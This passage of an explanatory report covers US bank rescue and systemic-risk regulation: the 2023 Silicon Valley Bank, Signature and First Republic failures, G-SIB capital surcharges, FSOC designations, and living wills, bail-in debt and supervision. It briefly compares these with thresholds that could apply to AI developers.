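The change means the exception can no longer protect a bank's shareholders. In 2008, Citigroup stayed open and its shareholders kept their shares, although the price had collapsed. Under the current law, the authorities must take the bank away from its owners before they can use the exception to protect depositors and other creditors. Officials were about as hard on Continental's owners in 1984, but the looser law at the time did not require them to be.

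Dodd-Frank also fits the cycle Kahn and Santos described, in which legislators ban the workaround from the last crisis. The Federal Reserve provided the next workaround. Congress had tightened the conditions for the Fed's emergency lending in 2010, but the Fed still responded aggressively to the COVID-19 pandemic and created a new lending programme in March 2023.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank

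Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) mainly served technology start-ups and their investors. It was the 16th-largest US bank, with assets of about $209 billion at the end of 2022. Signature Bank, in New York, was the 29th-largest, with about $110 billion. Between 2019 and 2021, SVB's assets grew by 198 percent and Signature's by 134 percent, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks, according to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025). Uninsured deposits funded much of this growth. When the two banks failed, about 88 percent of SVB's deposits and 67 percent of Signature's were above the insurance limit, which was by then $250,000.

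California's regulator closed SVB on Friday, March 10, 2023. The FDIC at first followed its usual course and moved only the insured deposits to a new bank it controlled. Over the weekend, officials collected withdrawal figures from banks across the country and found that several others with many uninsured depositors were struggling to meet withdrawals. Treasury staff also spoke to asset managers and a venture capital trade association, and banks similar to SVB contacted them. Some of these contacts stood to gain from a guarantee, but they also had information the government needed quickly.

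The FDIC and the Federal Reserve gave six grounds for the exception, which together describe how a panic might spread. If SVB's uninsured depositors lost money, depositors elsewhere would withdraw theirs. Other banks would then run short of cash and lend less. Companies would miss payrolls because they couldn't access their accounts, investors would lose confidence in similar banks, and the wider economy would suffer.

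On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature, and the Treasury Secretary approved the exception separately for SVB and Signature. The FDIC moved all deposits, about $119 billion from SVB and $88.6 billion from Signature, to temporary "bridge" banks. The rescue protected depositors in full but not shareholders or bondholders, so the Congressional Research Service describes it as a bailout of uninsured depositors rather than the banks or their leaders.

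The FDIC's estimate of the cost of protecting uninsured depositors changed several times. It was $15.8 billion in May 2023, when the FDIC's board voted three to two to propose the special assessment (ABA Banking Journal, 2023). By the end of March 2024 it had risen to $19.2 billion, out of total losses of $22.5 billion on the two banks, according to the FDIC. The fund would have had to bear the remaining $3.3 billion anyway, like the $1.2 billion in the worked example. The latest estimate is $16.7 billion.

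That figure implies that uninsured depositors, who had about $164 billion in the two banks when the banks failed, would otherwise have lost roughly 10 cents on the dollar. An average loss of that size would have hurt most companies but probably not ruined them. Uncertainty about the loss and delay in getting the money may have been more dangerous, which is consistent with the regulators' concern about payrolls.

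For seven quarters, 110 banks each paid a special assessment of 0.0336 percent a quarter on their uninsured deposits above $5 billion. Collections were on course to reach $16.9 billion, according to an FDIC staff memo, so in December 2025 the board cut the rate for the eighth and last quarter to 0.0297 percent. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would have paid about $265 million in all. RegAlert's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) explains that litigation with SVB Financial Trust could still change the final bill, and that banks will get credits against their ordinary insurance charges if they have overpaid.

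### First Republic

First Republic, another of the 30 largest US banks, failed on May 1, 2023, and the authorities did not use the exception. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, bought it and took on all its deposits, insured and uninsured. The FDIC judged the sale to be the least costly option and initially estimated that it would cost the deposit insurance fund about $13 billion. Shareholders and bondholders again received no protection.

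First Republic's large depositors therefore did as well as SVB's, but they had no promise of this until the sale. Unlike SVB, First Republic received an acceptable offer for the whole bank. The FDIC had almost no time to find a buyer for SVB, but First Republic had been in visible trouble for seven weeks, which gave potential buyers time to study it.

The sale also made the country's largest bank larger. Kress (2024) argues in *"Least-Cost" Resolution* that the least-cost rule generally increases concentration and instability because it gives too much weight to the insurance fund and ignores other important considerations. A very large bank can often outbid smaller rivals for a big failed one. Congress wrote the rule partly to limit too-big-to-fail rescues, but it can enlarge the banks most likely to need them.

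### A bank can become systemic over a weekend

SVB escaped the strictest tier of bank rules while it was open, partly because policymakers loosened the rules in 2018, and the authorities treated it as systemic two days after it closed. Its rules were lighter because policymakers had considered banks of its size less dangerous, not because it was systemically important, so its case doesn't show that systemic banks get light treatment throughout. Few people had thought of either SVB or Signature as too big to fail, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the failure of two mid-sized banks would have posed little risk in isolation.

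The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in 2023 were dangerous because other banks had similar weaknesses. FDIC staff found that investors were especially quick to lose confidence in banks that had both many uninsured depositors and unrealised losses on their securities. This is close to Acharya and Yorulmazer's "too many to fail" problem, in which banks get help because they are in trouble together. The authorities were also responding to market conditions that could change within days. In calmer markets, they might have let the two banks' uninsured depositors take a loss.

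By 2010, market observers had warned GAO that any official list of systemic firms would probably miss some risky institutions for a time, and that a firm's importance would depend partly on economic conditions outside it. A bank just below the threshold for stricter rules can therefore be lightly regulated before it fails, and its creditors can still receive special protection when it does.

The same could happen to an AI developer that falls just below a threshold for training compute or revenue. Being outside the upper tier would not mean that the government would let it collapse. But the government could not use the bank exception to rescue it, because the exception applies only to insured banks. A failed developer would normally enter bankruptcy, without an insurance fund to pay its customers or an industry levy to recover the cost.

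### Preventing panic and encouraging risk

Supporters of the exception can point out that financial crises often cost the economy far more than they cost the FDIC, and that officials can't wait for proof that a panic is spreading. The 2023 figures are consistent with a successful rescue. Withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the week after the failures and stabilised the week after that. Small banks' emergency borrowing had fallen sharply by the end of March.

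It is much harder to tell how bad things would have been without the exception. The Federal Reserve announced its new lending programme on the same day, so GAO considered it impossible to separate the effects of the two measures. The cost of insuring regional banks' debt against default kept rising until the end of March, and Credit Suisse also collapsed that month. Several other measures of stress never became extreme. Expected stock market volatility rose less than it had several times in 2022, and overall financial conditions remained looser than their average since 1971. Either the authorities acted in time, or the danger was smaller than they feared. The Congressional Research Service raises the second possibility, warning of officials with "itchy trigger fingers" and suggesting that other banks might have withstood the withdrawals without help.

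It is also uncertain how much moral hazard the exception creates. GAO reviewed 18 studies and interviewed four academics, and found general agreement that covering all deposits can encourage risk-taking. That finding concerns deposit guarantees in general and does not measure what banks did after March 2023. Some discipline remains because a failed bank's bondholders and shareholders can still lose everything.

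The exception could also favour large banks over small ones. It has no minimum bank size, but officials would struggle to argue that the failure of one small-town bank threatened the national economy. A company with $5 million to deposit may therefore feel safer at a bank whose failure would cause alarm. Depositors did move money to the 25 largest banks in the week of the failures, but the inflow was smaller than the outflow from other banks and did not last. Fewer depositors would have moved in the following days if the rescue had convinced everyone that all uninsured deposits were safe, and the shift would probably have lasted longer if it had convinced them that only the largest banks were safe.

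The exception probably helped calm the panic, and it probably also strengthened expectations of another rescue. Those expectations are harder to reverse than the guarantee itself. Economists told GAO after the 2008 crisis that even after officials end a guarantee, people may still believe the government will offer it in the next crisis.

### Reforms since 2023

Several proposals would make the exception less necessary. In May 2023, the FDIC favoured higher insurance limits for business payment accounts, which would protect payrolls without covering every large depositor. That August, regulators proposed that banks with at least $100 billion of assets issue a minimum amount of long-term debt. Holders of this debt can't join a run, and they would absorb losses before depositors did. Under guidance from August 2024, certain large banks should not assume in their resolution plans that the authorities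 will use the exception.

Congress has so far changed only the reporting requirements. Section 905 of the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law in July 2026, widens GAO's review and requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress within 90 days. The report must include examination records, evidence of mismanagement and an assessment of the regulator's own shortcomings (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*). The section takes effect in January 2027. It may make supervisors more careful, since they will have to account for their mistakes quickly, but it could also give them another reason to put off a closure.

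A separate proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 6547*, would add a second exception to the least-cost rule. It would let the FDIC accept a more expensive resolution to avoid further concentration among global systemically important banks. In a case like First Republic's, the FDIC could then choose a smaller buyer even if JPMorgan's offer was cheaper for the fund. The May version of the housing bill included a least-cost exception (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), but it was not among the banking provisions that became law. The Main Street Capital Access Act contained a similar section when the House Rules Committee prepared it for the floor. The House passed that bill by 270 votes to 155 on July 21, 2026 (Real Estate Roundtable, *House Passes Main Street Capital Access Act with Bipartisan Support*, 2026), and it went to the Senate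 the next day.

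## How a bank is labelled systemic and what the label costs

In 2023, officials decided over a weekend that two mid-sized banks were systemic, after one had already closed. For the largest banks, they decide in advance, and extra rules apply while the bank is still healthy. Placing a firm in a category with extra duties is called designation. International bank regulators designate mainly by formula, while the US council that can designate other financial companies relies on its members' judgement. The EU AI Act combines both methods for AI models. The bank regulators have designated about 30 banks every year since 2011, while the council has designated four companies in total, none of which still has the label.

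### The Basel formula

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, designed the formula that identifies global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The formula estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail. It has five categories, each worth a fifth of the score. The last column gives the scores of an invented bank.

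| Category | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, on and off the balance sheet | 400 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | 300 |
| Substitutability | Payments, custody, underwriting and trading that customers would have to move elsewhere | 250 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, and assets that are hard to value | 350 |
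| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 200 |

Each score is the bank's share of the total for a worldwide sample of large banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the sample's exposures total $100 trillion and the bank has $4 trillion of them, its share is 4 percent and its size score is 400. Most categories average several indicators, so a bank with 2.5 percent of the sample's foreign claims and 1.5 percent of its foreign liabilities would score 200 for cross-border activity. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, a bank that did all of the sample's business would score 10,000, leaving aside a cap on one category.

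The invented bank's five scores average 300. A bank becomes a G-SIB at 130 and must meet a capital surcharge, which is extra funding from shareholders above the ordinary minimum. The surcharge is a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky assets more heavily than safe ones. It starts at 1 percent for scores from 130 to 229 and rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points of score, up to 2.5 percent for scores from 430 to 529. It then rises by a full percentage point, to 3.5 percent, at the next step. A score of 300 means a surcharge of 1.5 percent, or $15 billion for a bank with $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets.

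The bank can lend out this $15 billion, but the money has to come from shareholders rather than lenders. If shareholders expect a return of 10 percent and lenders 5 percent, replacing $15 billion of debt with capital seems to cost the bank $750 million a year. The true cost is probably lower, because both groups should accept a smaller return from a safer bank. Some cost remains, partly because companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profits but not dividends.

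In 2013, the Basel Committee found that the substitutability category had more effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody, so it capped the score for this category alone at 500. If the invented bank scored 900 on substitutability instead of 250, the cap would lower its average from 430 to 350 and its surcharge from 2.5 to 2 percent.

Because the scores are shares of a total, they show how banks compare but not how dangerous the system is. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no score would change. A bank's score can also fall because its rivals have grown. Supervisors can partly correct the results by placing a bank in a higher or lower bucket (a band of scores with the same surcharge) than its score implies, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

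### The second American score

The federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile requires a US G-SIB to calculate its surcharge in two ways and meet the higher one. Method 1 is essentially the Basel formula. Method 2 replaces substitutability with a measure of short-term wholesale funding, which is money a bank borrows for short periods from companies and other financial firms. Continental Illinois relied heavily on such funding.

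Method 2 usually gives the higher figure because it awards roughly twice as many points for the four categories the methods share. Those categories give the invented bank 250 of its 300 points under method 1 and would give it about 500 under method 2. If short-term funding added 100 points, the score would be 600 and the surcharge 3 percent, or $30 billion instead of $15 billion. The gap is similar for JPMorgan Chase, whose surcharge under US rules was 4.5 percent in late 2025, while its place on the international list implied 2.5 percent.

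The gap also tends to widen over time. Method 1 compares a bank with the current worldwide total, so a bank that grows at the same rate as the others keeps its score. Method 2 multiplies the bank's dollar amounts by fixed numbers, which the Federal Reserve derived from data for 2012 and 2013. Inflation and economic growth therefore raise its Method 2 score even if its share of global business stays the same. US regulators have proposed changes to the surcharge.

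### The 2026 list

The Financial Stability Board publishes the list of G-SIBs each November and released the latest on November 25, 2026. The list has the same 29 banks as in 2025, according to *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经.

| Bucket | Basel surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
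| 2 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 1.0% | 16 banks, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

Only two banks changed bucket. BNP Paribas moved up from the second to the third, and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down from the second to the first. The complexity indicators had the largest effect on changes in scores, so a bank's score depends on more than its size.

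The Basel Committee designed the top bucket to be empty, with a 3.5 percent surcharge to discourage the largest banks from becoming even more systemically important. No bank has ever been in it. That would be expected if the deterrent works, but few banks would come close even without the surcharge, because reaching the bucket takes an average of 5.3 percent of the sample's business across the five categories. JPMorgan stayed in the fourth bucket after buying First Republic in 2023.

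### Designation by vote

The Basel formula applies only to banks, so a list based on it would not have included AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008. Congress therefore gave the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) its power over financial companies that aren't banks. That power doesn't extend to companies outside finance, so it probably doesn't cover most AI developers.

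To designate a company, FSOC must find that the company's distress or activities could threaten US financial stability. According to FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), at least two-thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, including the Treasury Secretary, who chairs the council. That means seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. A designated company comes under Federal Reserve supervision and enhanced prudential standards, which are stricter rules on matters such as capital, liquidity and stress tests.

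FSOC at first used numerical thresholds to choose which companies to study, but the final decision to designate one depended on its members' view of what would happen if the company got into trouble. Members could disagree about this. For example, the council's insurance expert voted against designating either Prudential or MetLife.

| Company | Designated | Label ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
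| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC removed it after the company shrank |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC removed it by six votes to three |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC removed it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal court struck it down |

### GE Capital shrinks

GE Capital was the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric and had more than $500 billion of assets when FSOC designated it. A&O Shearman's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Votes to Rescind Designation of GE Capital* (2016) lists GE Capital's reliance on short-term wholesale funding among FSOC's concerns. ThinkAdvisor's *FSOC votes to rescind GE Capital's SIFI designation* (2016) reported that GE Capital sold more than $150 billion of its business after the designation.

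GE Capital applied to lose the label on March 31, 2016. Its chief executive, Keith Sherin, said that the plan to "shrink the company and reduce our risk profile" had succeeded and that over 80 percent of the projected asset reduction was complete, according to American Banker's *GE Capital asks regulators to rescind SIFI label*. Staff from FSOC's member agencies met the company in April and May, and the council voted unanimously on June 28 to remove the label. DSNews reported that FSOC cited the asset sales, a new funding model and a corporate reorganisation, which had made the company "a much less significant participant" in US markets.

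Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued in *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016) that the release proved the law was working as designed. The case supports that view, since a company that FSOC considered dangerous became smaller and more stably funded, and the extra supervision then ended. It is less clear how much of the change the label caused, because General Electric also wanted to return to its industrial business and many of its investors had disliked the finance arm since 2008. Some of the risk also stayed in the system after the sales, as Wells Fargo, itself a G-SIB, bought a large part of GE Capital's commercial lending business.

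The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, wondered at the time whether another firm would need to do something as drastic to lose the label. Prudential lost it two years later while keeping its main businesses. By then President Trump's appointees had replaced many of the officials who had voted for the designations, so the result probably depended on who sat on the council as well as on what the company had done.

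### MetLife wins in court

The life insurer MetLife challenged its designation instead of shrinking. FSOC had identified two main ways trouble at MetLife could spread. Firms and people with money at stake in MetLife could suffer losses, and MetLife might have to sell assets so quickly that prices fell for everyone else. In March 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation. She found that FSOC had not followed its own guidance and had not considered the cost, as Hughes Hubbard's *Risk is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2016) explains.

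Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, read the 2012 guidance as a commitment to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. For MetLife, FSOC had assumed the distress and considered only its consequences. The guidance also defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of markets severe enough to significantly damage the broader economy. In Collyer's view, FSOC had not projected the losses that would show such an impairment. A US agency may change its policy, but it ordinarily has to acknowledge and explain the change, and FSOC maintained that it had not changed anything.

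On cost, Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that requires an agency to consider costs if the standard in the statute can reasonably be read to include them. The Dodd-Frank Act lets FSOC weigh any other "risk-related" factors it finds appropriate. MetLife argued that the cost of designation was one of these factors, because requirements that its competitors did not face would put it at a "significant and potentially insurmountable competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mondaq's *Float like a butterfly sting like a non SIFI*) and so weaken the company that the label was supposed to make safer. The size of the cost was hard to estimate because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its capital rules for designated insurers.

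Collyer did not rule that MetLife could fail harmlessly. The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on her reasoning.

The argument about likelihood is about what a designation is for. The Basel formula ignores how likely a bank is to fail, and FSOC had taken much the same approach to MetLife. The obvious weakness of this approach is that it treats a cautious company and a reckless one alike if their failures would do equal damage. But a test that includes likelihood requires a probability of failure, which nobody knows.

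Suppose that a company's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion and that designation would halve the chance of it. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, designation saves $250 million a year on average. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves $25 million. Supervision that costs $100 million a year is worth having only in the first case. Analysts can hardly tell these two cases apart for a company that has never failed, so whoever has to prove which case applies is likely to lose, and Collyer's ruling put that burden on FSOC.

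### The guidance changes in 2019, 2023 and 2026

FSOC has rewritten its guidance, or proposed to rewrite it, each time the White House has changed parties since then. In 2019, during President Trump's first term, it adopted tests much like the ones MetLife had successfully argued for in court. It dropped them in 2023 under President Biden, and in 2026 it proposed to bring most of them back.

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
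|---|---|---|---|
| Where FSOC starts | Risky activities, through existing regulators | Whichever tool suits the risk | Risky activities, through existing regulators |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assessment of how likely distress is | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat | Severe damage to the broader economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support economic activity | Severe damage to the broader economy |

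Under an activities-based approach, FSOC looks first for a risky product or practice across the market and asks the agencies that already regulate it to act. It considers designating a single company only if that doesn't work. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and an FSOC member, defended this as a way to deal with risks at their source. He also saw the cost-benefit analysis as a chance to ask whether bank-like regulation would reduce the risk at all, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. That is a fair question for an insurer, whose customers usually can't withdraw their money as fast as a bank's depositors can. The approach also avoids burdening one company while its competitors continue the same activity.

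FSOC can't make the other agencies act, because its formal recommendations to them are not binding. The 2026 proposal would have FSOC notify an agency of a risk in writing and request a reply by a deadline, but the agency would still choose its own response. Designation is the stronger tool because it brings in a supervisor with power over the whole company.

The 2026 proposal also goes beyond the 2019 version. FSOC would count obstacles to economic growth as possible risks to financial stability, including financial regulation that imposes "undue burdens". Before designating a company, it would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to deal with the risk within 180 days. Because FSOC accepts that failures are unpredictable, it would not have to show that distress was reasonably likely, but it would assess the likelihood to judge how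 much good a designation might do. Even so, Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation."

FSOC had not announced a final version of the proposal by early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance remains in force. The council voted unanimously on March 25 to publish the proposal (U.S. Treasury, 2026). It appeared in the Federal Register on March 30, and the comment period ended on May 14. In July the council reviewed the comments and was still working "toward finalizing the guidance", according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). The official summary of its September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory* (2026), mentions votes only on the budget and the minutes.

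These changes may matter less than the effort spent on them suggests. FSOC made its last designation in 2014, five years before it adopted the stricter tests. Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) pointed out that changes in the 2023 guidance could make new designations easier, but none followed. CIGFO, a council of inspectors general, found in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that FSOC's committee on designations had not met between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had not selected any company for designation. The auditors accepted that other committees were monitoring risks, and suggested changing the charter.

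A power that depends on judgement can therefore fall out of use without anyone repealing it. The Basel formula is harder to neglect because regulators must calculate the scores every year, and a bank that scores high enough joins the list unless someone argues for leaving it off.

### Year-end trimming and size thresholds

However, a formula is easier for firms to plan around. The Basel score relies mostly on year-end figures. Under the EU's version of the rule, reproduced in Eurlexa (2016), a bank whose financial year ends in June may still have to use its position on December 31. The surcharge also rises in steps, so a bank with a score of 335 and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets could reduce its required capital by $5 billion by cutting its score to 329.

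A bank could lower its systemic importance score without becoming much safer. Two banks with derivatives that offset each other can cancel them, which lowers both banks' complexity scores but leaves the risk they bear almost unchanged. A bank can also let short-term loans to other financial firms lapse in late December and make new ones in January.

*Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, a 2022 study by Markus Behn and three co-authors, found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at the end of the year, which lowered their surcharges. The effect was stronger for banks that had more to gain and for those that could adjust their balance sheets more easily. This is good evidence that the surcharge was part of the reason, because a general year-end slowdown would not obviously be stronger at those banks. The cutbacks make banks look less important than they are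 and can make some financial services scarcer around the new year. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures, so a bank would have to shrink for longer to get the same benefit.

Banks respond to simple size thresholds too. The Dodd-Frank Act attached new requirements to banks with more than $10 billion of assets and stricter ones to those with more than $50 billion. Without such rules, the number of banks should decline smoothly as size increases. If banks limit their growth to avoid the rules, more banks than expected will be just below a threshold and fewer just above it. The size of this distortion indicates how much profit banks will give up to avoid the rules, and so how much the rules cost them.

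Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao used this method in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023). They found that banks bunched below the thresholds and that the costs of regulation were substantial, but significantly lower than the banks' own estimates. A bank's behaviour is better evidence of these costs than its complaints, because it has a reason to exaggerate in public but loses money if it stays small unnecessarily. The result applies only to banks near the thresholds, and a G-SIB is far too large to escape the rules by growing a little more slowly.

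### Whether the label advertises protection

Critics of designation worry that lenders will read an official list of systemic firms as a list of firms the government will save. Lenders would then charge those firms less, and the label would be worth having despite the rules that come with it. But Congress made it one of FSOC's purposes to end the expectation that the government will shield large companies' shareholders, creditors and trading partners from losses.

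Companies' behaviour counts against the critics' view that the systemic label is a net benefit to the firms that hold it. MetLife went to court to lose the label, GE Capital applied to lose it after selling much of its business, and smaller banks limit their growth to avoid stricter rules.

But a company that loses the label does not necessarily lose the protection. AIG had no designation when the government rescued it in 2008, and Silicon Valley Bank was not a G-SIB when the authorities protected its depositors. Lenders can see that a company is very large without the label. MetLife may therefore have expected to escape the extra supervision and still keep most of whatever protection its size gave it. Its lawsuit shows that it expected the rules to cost more than any extra protection from the label was worth, but this is not evidence that size itself brings no protection.

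Evidence from before the 2008 crisis suggests that size was valuable when it came with fewer special rules. In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?*, Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani studied American bank mergers from 1991 to 2004. They estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in eight deals that took them past $100 billion of assets, a size that many people, including the buyers, then associated with the protection of being too big to fail. Some of that premium may have reflected other advantages of size, such as a wider branch network. After 2010, when crossing certain thresholds brought stricter rules, banks instead gave up profits to stay below them.

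## Resolution plans, close supervision and whether they worked

A capital surcharge makes a large bank less likely to fail but does little to make a failure easier to manage. Regulators therefore require the largest banks to plan their own closure and to issue debt that can absorb losses once their capital is gone. The plans and the debt are meant to make closing a large bank cheap enough that the supervisor would be willing to do it, as in the earlier worked example. Supervisors also put these banks through stress tests and examine them more closely than smaller ones.

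### Living wills

In the United States, a bank's living will must explain how the bank could go through ordinary bankruptcy in an orderly way, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). This is difficult because bankruptcy courts work slowly and the bank's customers need to make payments the next morning. The bank must identify the services that the economy can't do without and which of its companies provides each one. It must also estimate how much cash each company would need, and arrange for staff, contracts and computer systems to keep working after the parent company fails.

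The average G-SIB has over a thousand subsidiaries in more than 40 jurisdictions, according to the FSB's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021). Much of the value of a living will may therefore come from the changes a bank makes while it is healthy, such as closing redundant subsidiaries or moving cash to where it would be needed in a crisis.

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve review the plans together. They can declare a plan "not credible" if it has a serious weakness, called a deficiency. A milder weakness is called a shortcoming. If a bank doesn't fix a deficiency in time, the agencies can impose stricter capital or liquidity requirements or limit its growth, and they can eventually order it to sell businesses.

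In April 2016, nearly six years after Congress created the requirement, the agencies rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks: JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Bank of America, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon. The banks had until October 1 to fix them (ThinkAdvisor, *5 Big Banks' Living Wills Are Rejected*, 2016). A rejection has legal force only if both agencies agree. Only the FDIC objected to Goldman Sachs's plan, and only the Federal Reserve objected to Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced the deadline (Grosshandler, Krimminger and colleagues, *Fed, FDIC, and "Not Credible" Resolution Plans*, 2016).

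Four of the five banks fixed their deficiencies. In December 2016 the agencies decided that Wells Fargo had not, and barred it from setting up new foreign banking units or buying nonbank companies until it did, about four months later. This was a mild penalty for a bank whose business is mainly domestic, but the agencies had shown they were willing to publicly reject plans from most of the country's largest banks.

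The agencies' latest reviews, published on May 22, 2026, went much better for the banks. The agencies found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the plans of the eight largest US banks or of 56 foreign ones, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). Comptroller Gould, who sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the letters because he sees problems with the planning process itself (ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish 'living will' feedback* (2026)). Moore & Van Allen's *A Lighter Supervisory Touch but Not a Lower Bar* notes that the agencies no longer told banks how to refine their preparations and left them to find their own weak points.

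A clean result could mean that the banks have spent ten years solving the problems of 2016, or that the agencies now ask for less. Both are probably partly true. Either way, we don't know whether a plan would work, because no US G-SIB has had to use one.

### Debt that turns into capital

A bank can follow its plan only if somebody other than depositors or taxpayers covers the losses. G-SIBs therefore have to issue long-term bonds whose holders take losses next after the shareholders. Regulators call capital and these bonds together total loss-absorbing capacity, or TLAC. The international minimum has been 18 percent of risk-weighted assets since 2022.

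Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of assets. It owes $820 billion to depositors and other ordinary creditors and $100 billion to holders of these bonds. The remaining $80 billion is capital. The bank then loses $90 billion, which wipes out the shareholders' $80 billion and leaves it owing $10 billion more than it owns. The authorities cancel the old shares and convert the bonds into new shares, a step called a bail-in. The bank now has $910 billion of assets, $820 billion of debts and $90 billion of capital, which belongs to the former bondholders. They have lost $10 billion, but the depositors have lost nothing and the bank can keep operating.

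In the usual American design, the parent company issues the bonds and passes the money to its subsidiaries. Only the parent has to fail, while the subsidiaries that hold deposits and make payments keep operating. If bankruptcy looks too disruptive, the Dodd-Frank Act lets the FDIC take over the parent under a separate procedure, the Orderly Liquidation Authority.

Investors seem to take the risk of conversion seriously. The FSB found that these bonds pay more interest than similar debt that ranks ahead of them, and that the gap is wider at riskier banks. But a bank must keep replacing the bonds as they mature, and in a crisis there may be no buyers. During the market panic of March 2020, most banks outside the United States stopped issuing them until conditions improved, according to an addendum to the FSB's evaluation. American banks issued more that month than in any other month of 2020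 up to October.

Conversion also replaces a bank's lost capital without providing cash. A bank with $90 billion of fresh capital could still run out of cash within days if depositors did not trust it and withdrew their money.

### Stress tests and resident examiners

In a stress test, the supervisor invents a severe recession and calculates how much each bank would lose in it. A bank whose capital would fall from 12 percent of its risk-weighted assets to 8 percent needs a cushion of about 4 percentage points above the minimum to stay within the rules. Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used this projected fall to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. The test can find only weaknesses that matter in the chosen scenario, so a bank that does well in a recession with falling interest rates could still be ruined by rising ones.

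Examiners can look for problems that no scenario included. Each of the largest US banks has a dedicated team of examiners, some of whom work in the bank's offices all year, reading internal reports and questioning managers. According to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020), examiners give each bank a confidential rating from 1 (best) to 5 and usually deliver their findings as confidential "matters requiring attention". The bank proposes a remedy and a timetable, and the examiners track its progress. If the bank falls behind, supervisors can issue a public order, fine it, or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

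Keeping examiners' findings secret encourages managers to be frank and prevents a bad finding from starting a bank run. It also makes forbearance hard to detect, because outsiders can't tell whether the examiners missed a problem or found it years ago and kept extending the deadline to fix it.

### What extra supervision did to banks

Examiners spend two to three times as many hours on banks with poor ratings as on the best-rated ones, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with other banks would misleadingly make supervision look harmful.

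Hirtle and colleagues got around this by using the Federal Reserve's twelve regional districts, whose boundaries date from 1913 and no longer match where the banks are. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion of assets and the largest in the St. Louis district had $26 billion. A $20 billion bank would therefore be among the most important in St. Louis but fairly minor in New York. Examiners' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the top banks in each district, roughly the five largest, received at least twice the hours that their size, complexity and condition would predict.

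The study then matched each top bank with two similar banks in other districts that were not at the top of theirs, for every quarter from 1991 to 2014 in which it could find a match. The top banks differed from their matches in several ways:

| Measure | Top banks compared with their matches |
|---|---|
| Loans not being repaid as agreed | About 25 percent lower, as a share of loans |
| Volatility of earnings | About 40 percent lower |
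| Capital ratio | No clear difference |
| Profitability | No clear difference |
| Growth | Slightly faster, but possibly by chance |

The difference in bad loans is only weakly significant. Byambaa, Hirtle and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *How Does Supervision Affect Bank Performance during Downturns?* that most of the benefit came in industry downturns. Bank failures do the most harm at those times. By the study's estimate, 20 percent more supervisory hours reduced the risk of default about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would have. That is more than the Basel surcharge of most G-SIBs.

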